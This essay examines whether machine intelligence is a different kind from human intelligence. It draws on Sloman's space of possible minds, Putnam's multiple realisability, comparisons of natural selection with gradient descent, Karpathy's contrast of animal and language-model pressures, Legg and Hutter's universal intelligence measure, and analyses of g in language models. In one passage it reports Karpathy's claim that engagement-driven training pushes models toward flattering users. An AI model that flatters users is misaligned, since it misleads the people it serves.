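# Is machine intelligence one kind among many? The argument from evolution and its critics

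## Background: possible minds, natural selection and machine training

Machine intelligence is the capacity of computer systems to do things that require intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or holding a conversation. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this is the same capacity that people have, a different one that deserves the same name, or only an imitation. Much of the disagreement is about whether the process that produces a mind affects what kind of mind results. Natural selection produced the human brain, because ancestors whose nervous systems helped them find food, avoid predators and live with one another left more descendants. Engineers produce a large language model, the kind of neural network behind present-day chatbots, by adjusting billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, and then usually train it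 further on particular tasks. If these different processes lead to different kinds of mind, humans may be a poor guide to intelligence in general. If they don't, evolution and engineering can produce the same kind of intelligence.

### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave this debate much of its vocabulary. In his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", he observed that more than one sort of behaving system has a mind. He argued that it would therefore be more useful to compare such systems with one another than to ask the usual question of what separates things with minds from things without. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) summarises this programme as two tasks. The descriptive task is to survey what different minds can do. The exploratory task is to work out how different virtual machines would produce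 those abilities. A virtual machine is one described by what its software does (a chess program, say, or a word processor) and not by its circuits.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) includes the animal minds that have arisen on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and any that engineers might build. Yampolskiy offers a short proof that the space is infinite. If a mind's favourite number is N, we can copy it, change the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeat this forever. The proof works if a single fact is enough to make two minds distinct. But the question of kinds depends on how minds group together, and the proof is not much help with that, since nobody would say that two copies with different favourite numbers think in different ways.

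Sloman grouped possible minds by architecture, meaning the large-scale division of labour inside a system. His main example in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002) has three layers. A reactive layer responds immediately to triggers, and insects may have nothing more. A deliberative layer can represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. A third layer monitors and redirects the other two. A system either has such a component or lacks it, just as a working program cannot contain half of a conditional instruction, so Sloman expected the space of possible minds to contain many small jumps. He rejected both a single dividing line and the smooth continuum that people tend to propose when they cannot find one.

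Sloman concluded that words like "intelligence" and "understanding" express cluster concepts, meaning that each refers to a loose bundle of abilities with no agreed list of which ones are essential. Suppose a stroke destroys some of the abilities a patient uses to interpret language but leaves others. Sloman thought there might be no answer to whether the patient still understands language, and that a doctor would do better to find out which abilities remain.

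Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, distinguishes design space, the range of possible architectures, from niche space, the range of possible sets of requirements that an architecture might have to meet. The research problem is to map one onto the other. Usually several designs will satisfy the same niche, each with its own drawbacks. A newborn deer can soon run with the herd, while a newborn human can do almost nothing but has far more capacity to change. Neither design is simply better, and Sloman thought that arguments over the one correct test of performance were silly for the same reason. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's, covers a tiny part of niche space, so a machine could pass it and still be unable to fly an airliner.

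Sloman also asked which designs can be reached from which others. A tadpole becomes a frog within one lifetime, but probably no environment would turn a frog's egg into a giraffe. Changes of that size take many generations or, in an artefact, major re-engineering. Niches also change, because organisms are part of each other's surroundings. A faster predator, for example, changes the requirements on its prey. These questions connect the study of possible minds to evolution, because a design can be possible even if it was never on a path that evolution took.

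### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

For this comparison, we can provisionally define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals across a range of environments. This is close to the informal definition of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which *What is AI, what is it not* (2025) quotes as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range matters because a chess program that can do nothing else still achieves its goal, but in only one environment.

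A definition of intelligence can be more or less satisfactory, but it can't be correct in the way a chemical formula is. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held this view of definitions of vague everyday concepts, and he judged them by their similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, for example, would be exact but useless. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions by Carnap's tests and prefers one built on accurate prediction together with the ability to benefit from it. The goal-based definition has the advantage that it fits animals, people and machines without mentioning what they are made of or how they came about. But anyone who thinks origins or bodies are essential to intelligence will say that it leaves out the main thing.

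*What is AI, what is it not* reports a common complaint that a system could meet the definition without understanding anything. Shanahan gives an example. He ran a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from scratch, and watched it play Space Invaders. It played badly for hours but eventually became very good, and it reached or passed human level on many such games. Yet Shanahan judged that it had no real understanding of the game, because it did not represent the game as people do, in terms of objects, movements and rules about what follows what. The program is far simpler than current systems, and his verdict does not carry over to them. But the example shows how someone can accept that a system is competent, meaning that it reliably succeeds at a task, without accepting that it understands the task. Understanding involves at least a grasp of how things are connected that can be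 used in new cases, but people disagree about what more it requires.

A further question is whether an intelligent system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, such as feeling pain. Shanahan can imagine a machine that has a clear awareness of its surroundings but cannot suffer, and he doubts that human-level intelligence requires consciousness. Others disagree, and the definition of intelligence above is compatible with either view.

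### The same capacity in different materials

Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the claim that physically different systems can produce the same mental capacity. The claim bears on whether a silicon machine could have a capacity that people have because of their brains. Mousetraps are a simple analogy. One uses a sprung metal bar, another a box with a falling door, and a third a board covered in glue. They share no mechanism, but all are mousetraps because they catch mice.

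Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), as an argument against "brain-state" theorists, who held that every type of mental state is identical to some type of physical-chemical state of the brain. Putnam argued that if pain were such a state, the same physical-chemical state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and in any extraterrestrial creature that can feel pain, and it could not occur in any creature that cannot. Because the theory covers all mental states, a single exception would refute it, such as hunger having a different physical basis in a mammal and an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such an exception exists. He proposed instead that mental states are functional states, so that a state counts as hunger because of how it relates to sensory inputs, other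 states and behaviour.

He conceded that evolution sometimes repeats itself. The eyes of octopuses and mammals are almost identical in structure although they developed from different kinds of cells, so he thought pain might conceivably have the same physical basis everywhere, though he called this an ambitious hypothesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes the replies. David Lewis used the example of a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent, but all three can be true if there is one winning number per week. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, and the identity theorist need only specify which creatures are meant. Other critics challenged the premise itself, arguing that neuroscientists routinely and successfully assume that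 mechanisms are continuous across species.

At most, the argument shows that a computer could have some human capacity. Whether any computer does is an empirical question. The argument is also about whether one capacity can exist in different materials, not whether there are several kinds of intelligence. Someone can accept it and still think that trained machines are nothing like people.

### How natural selection works

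Natural selection produces complicated working organs, but it is not a mind. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, classes it as an optimisation process, meaning one that produces things that do well by some measure, whether or not it involves thought.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it in 1970, which Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes. Individuals in a population differ. The differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. And offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Where all three hold, the population changes. Suppose that some finches have long beaks, that the trait passes from parent to chick, and that long-beaked birds leave slightly more young. If p is the share of long-beaked birds and s is their advantage, the share grows in each generation by

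Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

If long beaks give an advantage of one per cent (s = 0.01) and half the population has them, their share rises by only a quarter of a percentage point in a generation. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent takes about 920 generations.

Small gains add up because selection keeps them. Arthur illustrates this with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a lock of 23 lettered wheels that opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone spinning all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on the phrase, but only about ten minutes if they could fix each wheel as soon as it showed the right letter. Arthur stresses that real selection has no target phrase. The lock models only the speed gained by building on what already works.

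### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. Text is coded as numbers before it goes in, and the result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights, so the output is nonsense at first. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. A method called gradient descent then computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) writes the rule as ẋ = −α∇U(x), where x is the weights, U is the loss and α is the pace of change.

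Pretraining applies this method to a vast amount of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 20 per cent, the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.6. At 90 per cent it would be about 0.1. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label them. Over trillions of predictions the network learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing, because these all help it predict what comes next. The resulting model continues text, whether or not the continuation is useful.

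Reinforcement learning uses a different signal: the system receives a reward for what it does, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In Shanahan's Atari example, the reward came from the game's score. A language model might write several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program then checks the final answers. Training raises the probability of the text in the solutions that passed and lowers it for the rest. In other cases the reward comes from people's ratings, or from a second model that imitates those ratings. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, which is one reason pretraining comes first.

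| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits, across a population | The weights of one network, from step to step | The model's attempts at a task |
| What sets the score | Survival and reproduction | The actual next piece of text | A game, a checking program or human ratings |
| What persists | Genes of the individuals that reproduced | Weight changes that improve prediction | Weight changes that favour rewarded attempts |
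| Time | Often hundreds of generations or more for one trait; billions of years for life on Earth | Typically weeks or months | Hours for a simple game; days to months for a large model |

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares machine training to natural selection, treating the random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as the selecting force. It notes that gradient descent is strongly directed, whereas mutations arise without regard to their usefulness. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* supports a closer comparison by proving that if a network's weights are changed at random, and each change is accepted or rejected according to its effect on the loss, the process amounts to gradient descent with added noise, provided that the changes are small. This holds even for a single network, without a population. *Towards a Theory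 of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) reverses the comparison and models evolution as the training of a network, with the changing environment as its data.

Training and natural selection differ in two ways that the mathematics does not remove. First, engineers choose what a network's score rewards, whereas nobody chose reproduction as the measure of success in evolution. Second, an animal is born with the results of evolution and then learns during its life, while a network that starts from random weights must get the equivalent of both from training, apart from what engineers build into its architecture. Pretraining therefore has no exact counterpart in biology, and writers have some grounds for comparing it to either evolution or childhood.

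There are three competing views of what these facts imply about machine intelligence. The first is that human intelligence is one kind among many, shaped by the particular problems that human ancestors faced, and that trained machines have another kind. The second is that intelligence is a single general capacity, which animals, people and machines can have to different degrees. The third is that only living things have intelligence, or at least understanding, and that a machine can only imitate it.

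## First view: human intelligence is one kind among many

People who hold the first view accept that machines can be intelligent. They deny that machines are becoming intelligent in the way that people are. The argument runs:

1. Natural selection fits a species' mind to the problems that affected its ancestors' survival and reproduction.
2. Human ancestors faced only a small share of the problems that a mind could face.
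3. Engineers fit trained machines to other problems, such as predicting text and passing tests.
4. Trained machines should therefore have a different kind of mind from ours.

### Minds fitted to problems

Desert ants illustrate the first premise. They live on ground with almost no landmarks, so an ant looking for food keeps track of how far and in which directions it has walked, and uses this to work out its way home. This method would work badly in a forest, where there are many obstacles and plenty of landmarks. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides seeds in thousands of places, has an extraordinary memory for locations, while other birds find their way by quite different means. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives both examples in support of intelligence pluralism, the position that there are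 many cognitive capacities and no common standard for ranking them.

A realist, in their terms, thinks intelligence is one universal capacity. The realist would reply that the ant and a human hiker both have to plan a route under uncertainty and differ only in how they do it. The pluralist answers that human observers impose the description "planning a route" on the ant. This dispute is hard to settle, but the first premise doesn't depend on it, because ants and hikers each have a method that suits their surroundings whether they have one problem or two.

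Strict pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues point out. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then almost every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer usefully distinguishes one species from another. The first view is therefore stronger if its proponents keep a single definition of intelligence and claim only that things can satisfy it in very different ways.

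In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) support the second premise with examples of what people are bad at. We learn language easily but find abstract logic hard. Our working memory is tiny, and we read and calculate slowly. We can't sense electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, in the Earth's crust or in interstellar space. The AI researcher Yann LeCun likewise calls humans specialists. The claim is that the human range is small compared with everything a mind might do, not compared with what an ant can do.

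But people also prove theorems and play chess, and no ancestor's survival depended on either. So the fit between human minds and ancestral problems must be fairly loose.

### Karpathy's two lists

The third premise needs an account of what training rewards. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who joined Anthropic in 2026, gives one in his November 2025 blog post *The space of minds*. He describes the space of intelligences as large. Because one particular kind of optimisation produced all animal intelligence, he describes that intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud of points. He then lists the pressures on animals and on language models.

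An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world, and Karpathy connects this with a continuous sense of self and a drive for self-preservation. Natural selection rewards reproduction, so animals have strong drives for power, status and dominance, along with ready-made responses such as fear, anger and disgust. Social life leads brains to devote much of their capacity to reading others, bonding, and keeping track of allies and enemies. An animal also has to balance using what it knows against learning more, which favours curiosity, play and an internal model of the world.

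Language models get most of their training signal from predicting human text. This makes a model an imitator that can write like almost anyone in its data, and in Karpathy's account everything else is added on top of that. Reinforcement learning on sets of problems then favours guessing what kind of task the model faces and what will earn the reward. Companies also compare versions of a model on many users and prefer those that bring people back each day, which favours flattery. Karpathy writes of a model's "urge" and its craving for approval, but his argument depends only on how models tend to behave.

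His last item is the uneven ability profile. Animals live among rivals and predators and have to do many things well, since "failing at any task means death". A language model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" doesn't die, so there is less pressure on it to be good at everything. The quoted claim is exaggerated, since most failures don't kill an animal and a trait can spread through a population on a one per cent advantage. But the reasoning still holds if the claim is weakened, and it also applies to people, since being slow at long division didn't cause our ancestors to have fewer children.

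Karpathy names several other differences between brains and language models. They are made of different materials. Gradient descent trains the networks, and nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses. An animal learns continuously, while a model typically starts each conversation from the same fixed weights. But he thinks the objective matters most, because it "dictates asymptotics", or determines what a system approaches as optimisation continues. On this account, systems made of different materials would become more alike if the same objective shaped them for long enough, while different objectives would make even systems of the same material diverge. The first view can therefore accept multiple realisability, since it doesn't attribute the differences between machines and us to silicon.

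The weak point is "for long enough", because no real system reaches the limit of its optimisation, and short of that limit its starting point and materials still matter. Karpathy's favourite example shows how much a starting point can matter. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he described a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth because evolution built in the ability. Engineers can't run evolution, he said, so they imitate the text people have put on the internet and begin from a different point in the space of intelligences. Patel objected that evolution passes on a method of learning, not knowledge, because about three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both, since the network picks up facts and also develops general procedures, such as learning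 a pattern from a few examples in the prompt.

He also told Patel that engineers could and should make the models more animal-like over time. We would expect this to be possible if the objective determines the kind of intelligence, but it means that the difference in kind depends on current training methods and could shrink.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but he also concedes that the contact is muddled because the models absorb so much human writing. That is why he had earlier called them ghosts. Some of their resemblances to human minds surprised him. He told Patel that what a model retains from training is like a hazy memory of something read a year ago, while the text in front of it works more like a person's working memory.

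By April 2026 Karpathy was cautious about how useful the idea is. In an on-stage interview, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he called it "a little bit of philosophizing" and said he could not derive from it any obvious ways to improve a system. He was more specific about why models' abilities are uneven, saying that models are strongest where a program can check the answers and where the companies care about the result. He gave chess as an example of the companies' influence. GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor, and many people took this for general progress, but he said someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to pretraining.

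### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual picture of intelligence the linear model. It places all intelligent beings on a single scale from less to more intelligent, and AI is supposed to climb from narrow programs through human level to superintelligence. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who pointed out that "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, don't fit on this scale.

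Their definition of intelligence is close to the provisional one given earlier, and they add that the more kinds of goal and environment a system can manage, the more general its intelligence. But there is no natural list of goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. Suppose that one system scores 9 at mathematics and 3 at interpreting everyday scenes, while another scores 4 and 8. If mathematics has weight w and scenes have weight 1 − w, the first system comes out ahead when

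9w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w),

which is true only when w is greater than one half. Nothing in the scores tells us what w should be. With thousands of tasks the choice is wider still, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single number would be arbitrary, since an equally plausible measure would give a very different one.

This prevents a ranking only while each system is better at something. If one were better at both tasks, it would rank higher under every weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, but they could be wrong.

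Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a comparison to ourselves. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it is like ours, and otherwise strange. It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as we do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. The Turing test measures only outward familiarity. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but even octopuses have bodies, look for food and mate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI is the strangest intelligence people have yet met, because AI systems share none of these traits and their makers choose their goals.

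That conclusion is less secure than the argument against ranking. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) also separates how capable a system is from how far it lies from human constraints. It treats a system as a point in a space of abilities, and suggests measuring competence by the point's magnitude and alienness by its distance from the human point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weights rules out both measurements, because distance also depends on how much each dimension counts. An octopus is nearer to us in bodily life, while a chatbot that can discuss a novel is nearer in conversation, so there may be no single answer to which of them is stranger.

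Strange intelligence does change what we should infer from a mistake. Early in 2026, a question circulated online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026). According to his forum post on the results, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 42 of them chose walking on a single run, and only five consistently chose driving when he repeated the question ten times. Sceptics took the errors as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, as IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means* describes.

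Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject that kind of inference. On a linear scale, a mistake that no person would make puts a system below every person. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot, and people have those too. Nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence, and the altered images that fool image-recognition programs don't prove that machines lack it either. (People also make the car wash mistake. Nearly three in ten of the 10,000 people who answered the question for comparison chose walking.) In the April interview, Karpathy found it insane that a leading model could restructure a program of 100,000 lines and still tell him to walk. On the many-dimensional view, a model can be good at the first task and bad at the second without contradiction.

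The same reasoning applies when machines succeed. IQ tests may be informative about people because people who solve the puzzles well tend to have other abilities too. Language models score above the human average on such tests, but that correlation need not hold for a different sort of system. Similarly, a brilliant result in mathematics is evidence of ability in mathematics, but not necessarily of other abilities.

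Both points concern single results or small sets of them. Many varied failures would be evidence of a general weakness, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny this. They acknowledge that their case also depends on abilities being only weakly correlated. If machines that did better at one thing reliably did better at nearly everything, a single scale would lose little information. Individual errors are also a poor guide because they go out of date. Karpathy thought developers had already fixed the strawberry error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people, but that gap may close too.

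### Maps of possible cognition

Karpathy's cloud of points is a metaphor, but Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) try to draw actual maps of cognition in *Cognition spaces*. They borrow a method from biology, where researchers choose a few dimensions, place known organisms along them and look for missing combinations. They count any capacity to sense, process and act on information as cognition, so their examples begin with single cells.

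The first map covers living systems without a nervous system, plus a few that have one, to mark the border. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and developmental complexity, or how much the system depends on growth. It includes bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots, which are small moving clusters that researchers build from animal cells. The second map covers animals with neurons, together with robots and software. Its axes are computational complexity, the complexity of interactions between individuals, and agency. Ant colonies rank high on interaction although each ant is simple. Honeybees rank higher than ants on agency because individual bees learn and remember more.

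The third map shows pairs of a person and an AI system. In the text, its axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, the person's control over the interaction, and the depth of exchange, but the caption lists human cognitive complexity instead of control. Tools such as a robot vacuum cleaner are at one end, followed by language models that work as collaborators. Tightly coupled pairs, such as a person with a brain implant, are at the far end.

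On all three maps the known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. The clearest gap is on the second map, where artificial systems combine high computational complexity with low agency. Solé and colleagues define agency as the capacity of a system to keep itself in existence by regulating its dealings with its environment. They also give a formula,

A = |∂J/∂π|,

in which π is the system's rule for choosing actions and J is how far it can expect to stay from breakdown over some period. Agency is high if a change in the rule makes a large difference to survival. A fish that stops avoiding predators will soon be dead, but a language model that answers badly can be running again tomorrow, since its operators can copy, pause and restart it.

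This puts Karpathy's point about death in mathematical form, and it marks a real difference between animals and present machines. But the gap depends a lot on how the third axis is defined. An axis that measures self-maintenance will separate organisms from software however well the software reasons, and a different one might have put some machines next to people. Solé and colleagues also say that their maps are not metric, meaning that they placed systems relative to one another without measuring distances. The clusters are therefore an informed sketch and do not show that minds come in separate kinds.

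The empty regions are also ambiguous. Solé and colleagues write that the gaps in the first map are possible forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have produced so far. Elsewhere they attribute gaps to deep constraints and trade-offs. The difference matters for the first view. If the gaps are merely untried, there may be many more kinds of mind to build, but if they reflect constraints, the possible minds may be few and much like the ones we know. At least one gap was merely untried, since the part of the third map with high cognitive complexity and rich conversation was largely empty until large language models arrived.

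### From different origins to different minds

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Different pressures will produce different minds only if more than one design works. The lock with 23 lettered wheels, used earlier to illustrate cumulative selection, shows why. The slow and fast methods are very different, but both end with the same phrase because only one phrase opens the lock. If a million phrases opened it, the result would depend heavily on the method.

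We don't know whether intelligence can be achieved in many ways or only a few. The infinite space of conceivable minds doesn't settle this, because few of those minds may be workable. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI is under different pressures from those of evolution, but speculates that there may be relatively few workable solutions, so that systems with different histories and materials arrive at similar behaviour and internal representations. If this is right, the third premise could be true and the conclusion false.

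Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly answer this by comparing AI to the separate evolution of flight in different lineages. The animals all fly, but with different equipment, so they fail in different conditions. Similarly, Karpathy suggests, in a line Lei Hua quotes in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, that his ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. Planes and birds both stay up because air flows over their wings, but only birds flap. Whether engineers found the same solution as evolution therefore depends on whether we focus on the wings or the engine. We can't test whether two things are "different in kind" until we state which features matter.

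The human writing in the training data is a further problem for the argument, and a larger one than Karpathy suggests. It connects his two lists, because the people who wrote it had the fears, rivalries and friendships on the first. A network predicts the next line of a quarrel better if it has information about how people take offence. The pressures on human ancestors therefore affect the model indirectly, through the text. This doesn't make the model a person, because it has to predict every writer and doesn't need a stable character or a body of its own. But it is a reason to expect the model to be more like humans than the difference in objectives alone would suggest.

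The argument is strongest for systems that learn without human examples. Shanahan's Atari program learned only from the screen and the score. A chatbot is a less clear case because it learns from human sources, though reinforcement learning may take it further from them as it becomes a larger part of training.

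## Second view: intelligence is one general capacity

People who hold the second view can accept most of the argument from different pressures. They think intelligence is a capacity like speed, and we can ask which of two cars is faster even if their engines are quite different.

This capacity is hard to define without just describing people. Legg and Hutter made the most precise attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies and robots. They could not use IQ, which only compares a person with a group of other people, or the Turing test, which a machine can pass only by imitating human weaknesses such as being slow at arithmetic.

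### A single score for any agent

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so always guessing one works well. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, test or practical problem fits this form.

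They define an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where Σ means that we add up the results for every environment μ in a set E. The other symbols are:

- π is the agent, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is a single environment. It includes the goal, because the environment pays out the reward.
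- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
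- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth number is 58. An agent that expects 10 will do better in simple environments, so it will score higher.

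Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low. It could only play chess, which has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude learner, which only tallies which actions led to rewards, would score higher. They did not know how well people would score, but they thought some learning algorithms might not be far behind us, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because no program can compute K in every case.

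The measure does not depend on how an agent works. Legg and Hutter accept that a machine could get a high score by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table, and they would still call it intelligent. In their view, understanding matters only if it improves performance somewhere, in which case the score already reflects it.

### The choice of reference machine

Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected to single scales on the ground that no weighting of tasks is the correct one. Legg and Hutter's weights still depend on a choice, though they seem to answer this objection by coming from mathematics rather than from anyone's opinion about which tasks matter.

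Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B can expect 0.4 and 0.8. If the shortest program for the first environment is one bit long and the shortest for the second is two bits long, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4:

A: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.2) = 0.50

B: (1/2 × 0.4) + (1/4 × 0.8) = 0.40

A is more intelligent. If the second environment has the shorter program, the weights change places:

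A: (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/2 × 0.2) = 0.325

B: (1/4 × 0.4) + (1/2 × 0.8) = 0.50

Now B is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. The reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, determines which environment has the shorter program. For example, mazes have short programs on a machine with a built-in command for drawing them.

The choice of machine has little effect on complexity itself. One machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by a limited number of bits. But the weights use K as an exponent, so a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

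In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. They imagine an environment in which one first move brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. Some reference machines give this environment almost all the weight. Any agent that happens to make the right first move then scores close to the maximum, however foolish it is afterwards, and AIXI scores close to zero if it happens to start with the wrong one. They also proved that every agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, scores near the top under some reference machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

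A bad choice of reference machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly. If its starting assumptions make disaster overwhelmingly likely whenever it departs from some habit, it will keep to the habit and never discover that the assumptions were wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration can reduce this problem. The score would still depend on the reference machine, however.

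Defenders reply that these reference machines are contrived. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Legg and Joel Veness tested a practical version of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They used random programs from one simple reference machine as environments, and the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Small changes to the machine made no important difference. Apart from these variations, they had tried only one machine, but it was the first they tried, which gave them some hope that it was not unusual.

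This is a fair reply to the most extreme cases, since a scale can be useful even if someone could sabotage it. But the reply needs an account of what makes a reference machine natural, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable way to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. We could instead require a short translator to some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

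Another problem remains even with a natural machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, though almost all environments are more complex than that. A realistic simulation of a hospital would need far more than 100 bits, so its weight would be less than 10⁻³⁰. An agent that could run the hospital would get almost no credit for doing so, and its score would depend almost entirely on how well it did in very simple games.

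### Do abilities rise together?

A formula can turn any collection of abilities into one number, just as we could add a person's height to their savings. The number measures a single capacity only if the abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conceded that a single scale would lose little information if the abilities were correlated.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why IQ tests are informative. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain this pattern. Psychologists usually estimate g by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same method to 19 language models' scores on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition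 mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

This result supports the second view less strongly than it appears to, partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which makes all the scores rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies improve them with the well-known tests in mind. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a statistical g, which only summarises the scores, from a capacity that causes them, and his figures establish only the statistical g.

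The pattern may also be weakening. On four of the tests, one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun to release systems that reason at length before answering. Krakauer takes this as a sign of growing specialisation, though he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

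Even a very strong correlation among language models would show only that we can rank them against one another, not that we can place them on the same scale as people. Similarly, height and shoe size are correlated in humans, but this doesn't help us compare a human with a snake.

### Are humans general?

LeCun argues that people, the usual example of general intelligence, don't have it. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our feeling of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reports the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

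Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was thinking of a Turing machine, a mathematical model that can carry out any calculation a computer can. He wrote that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

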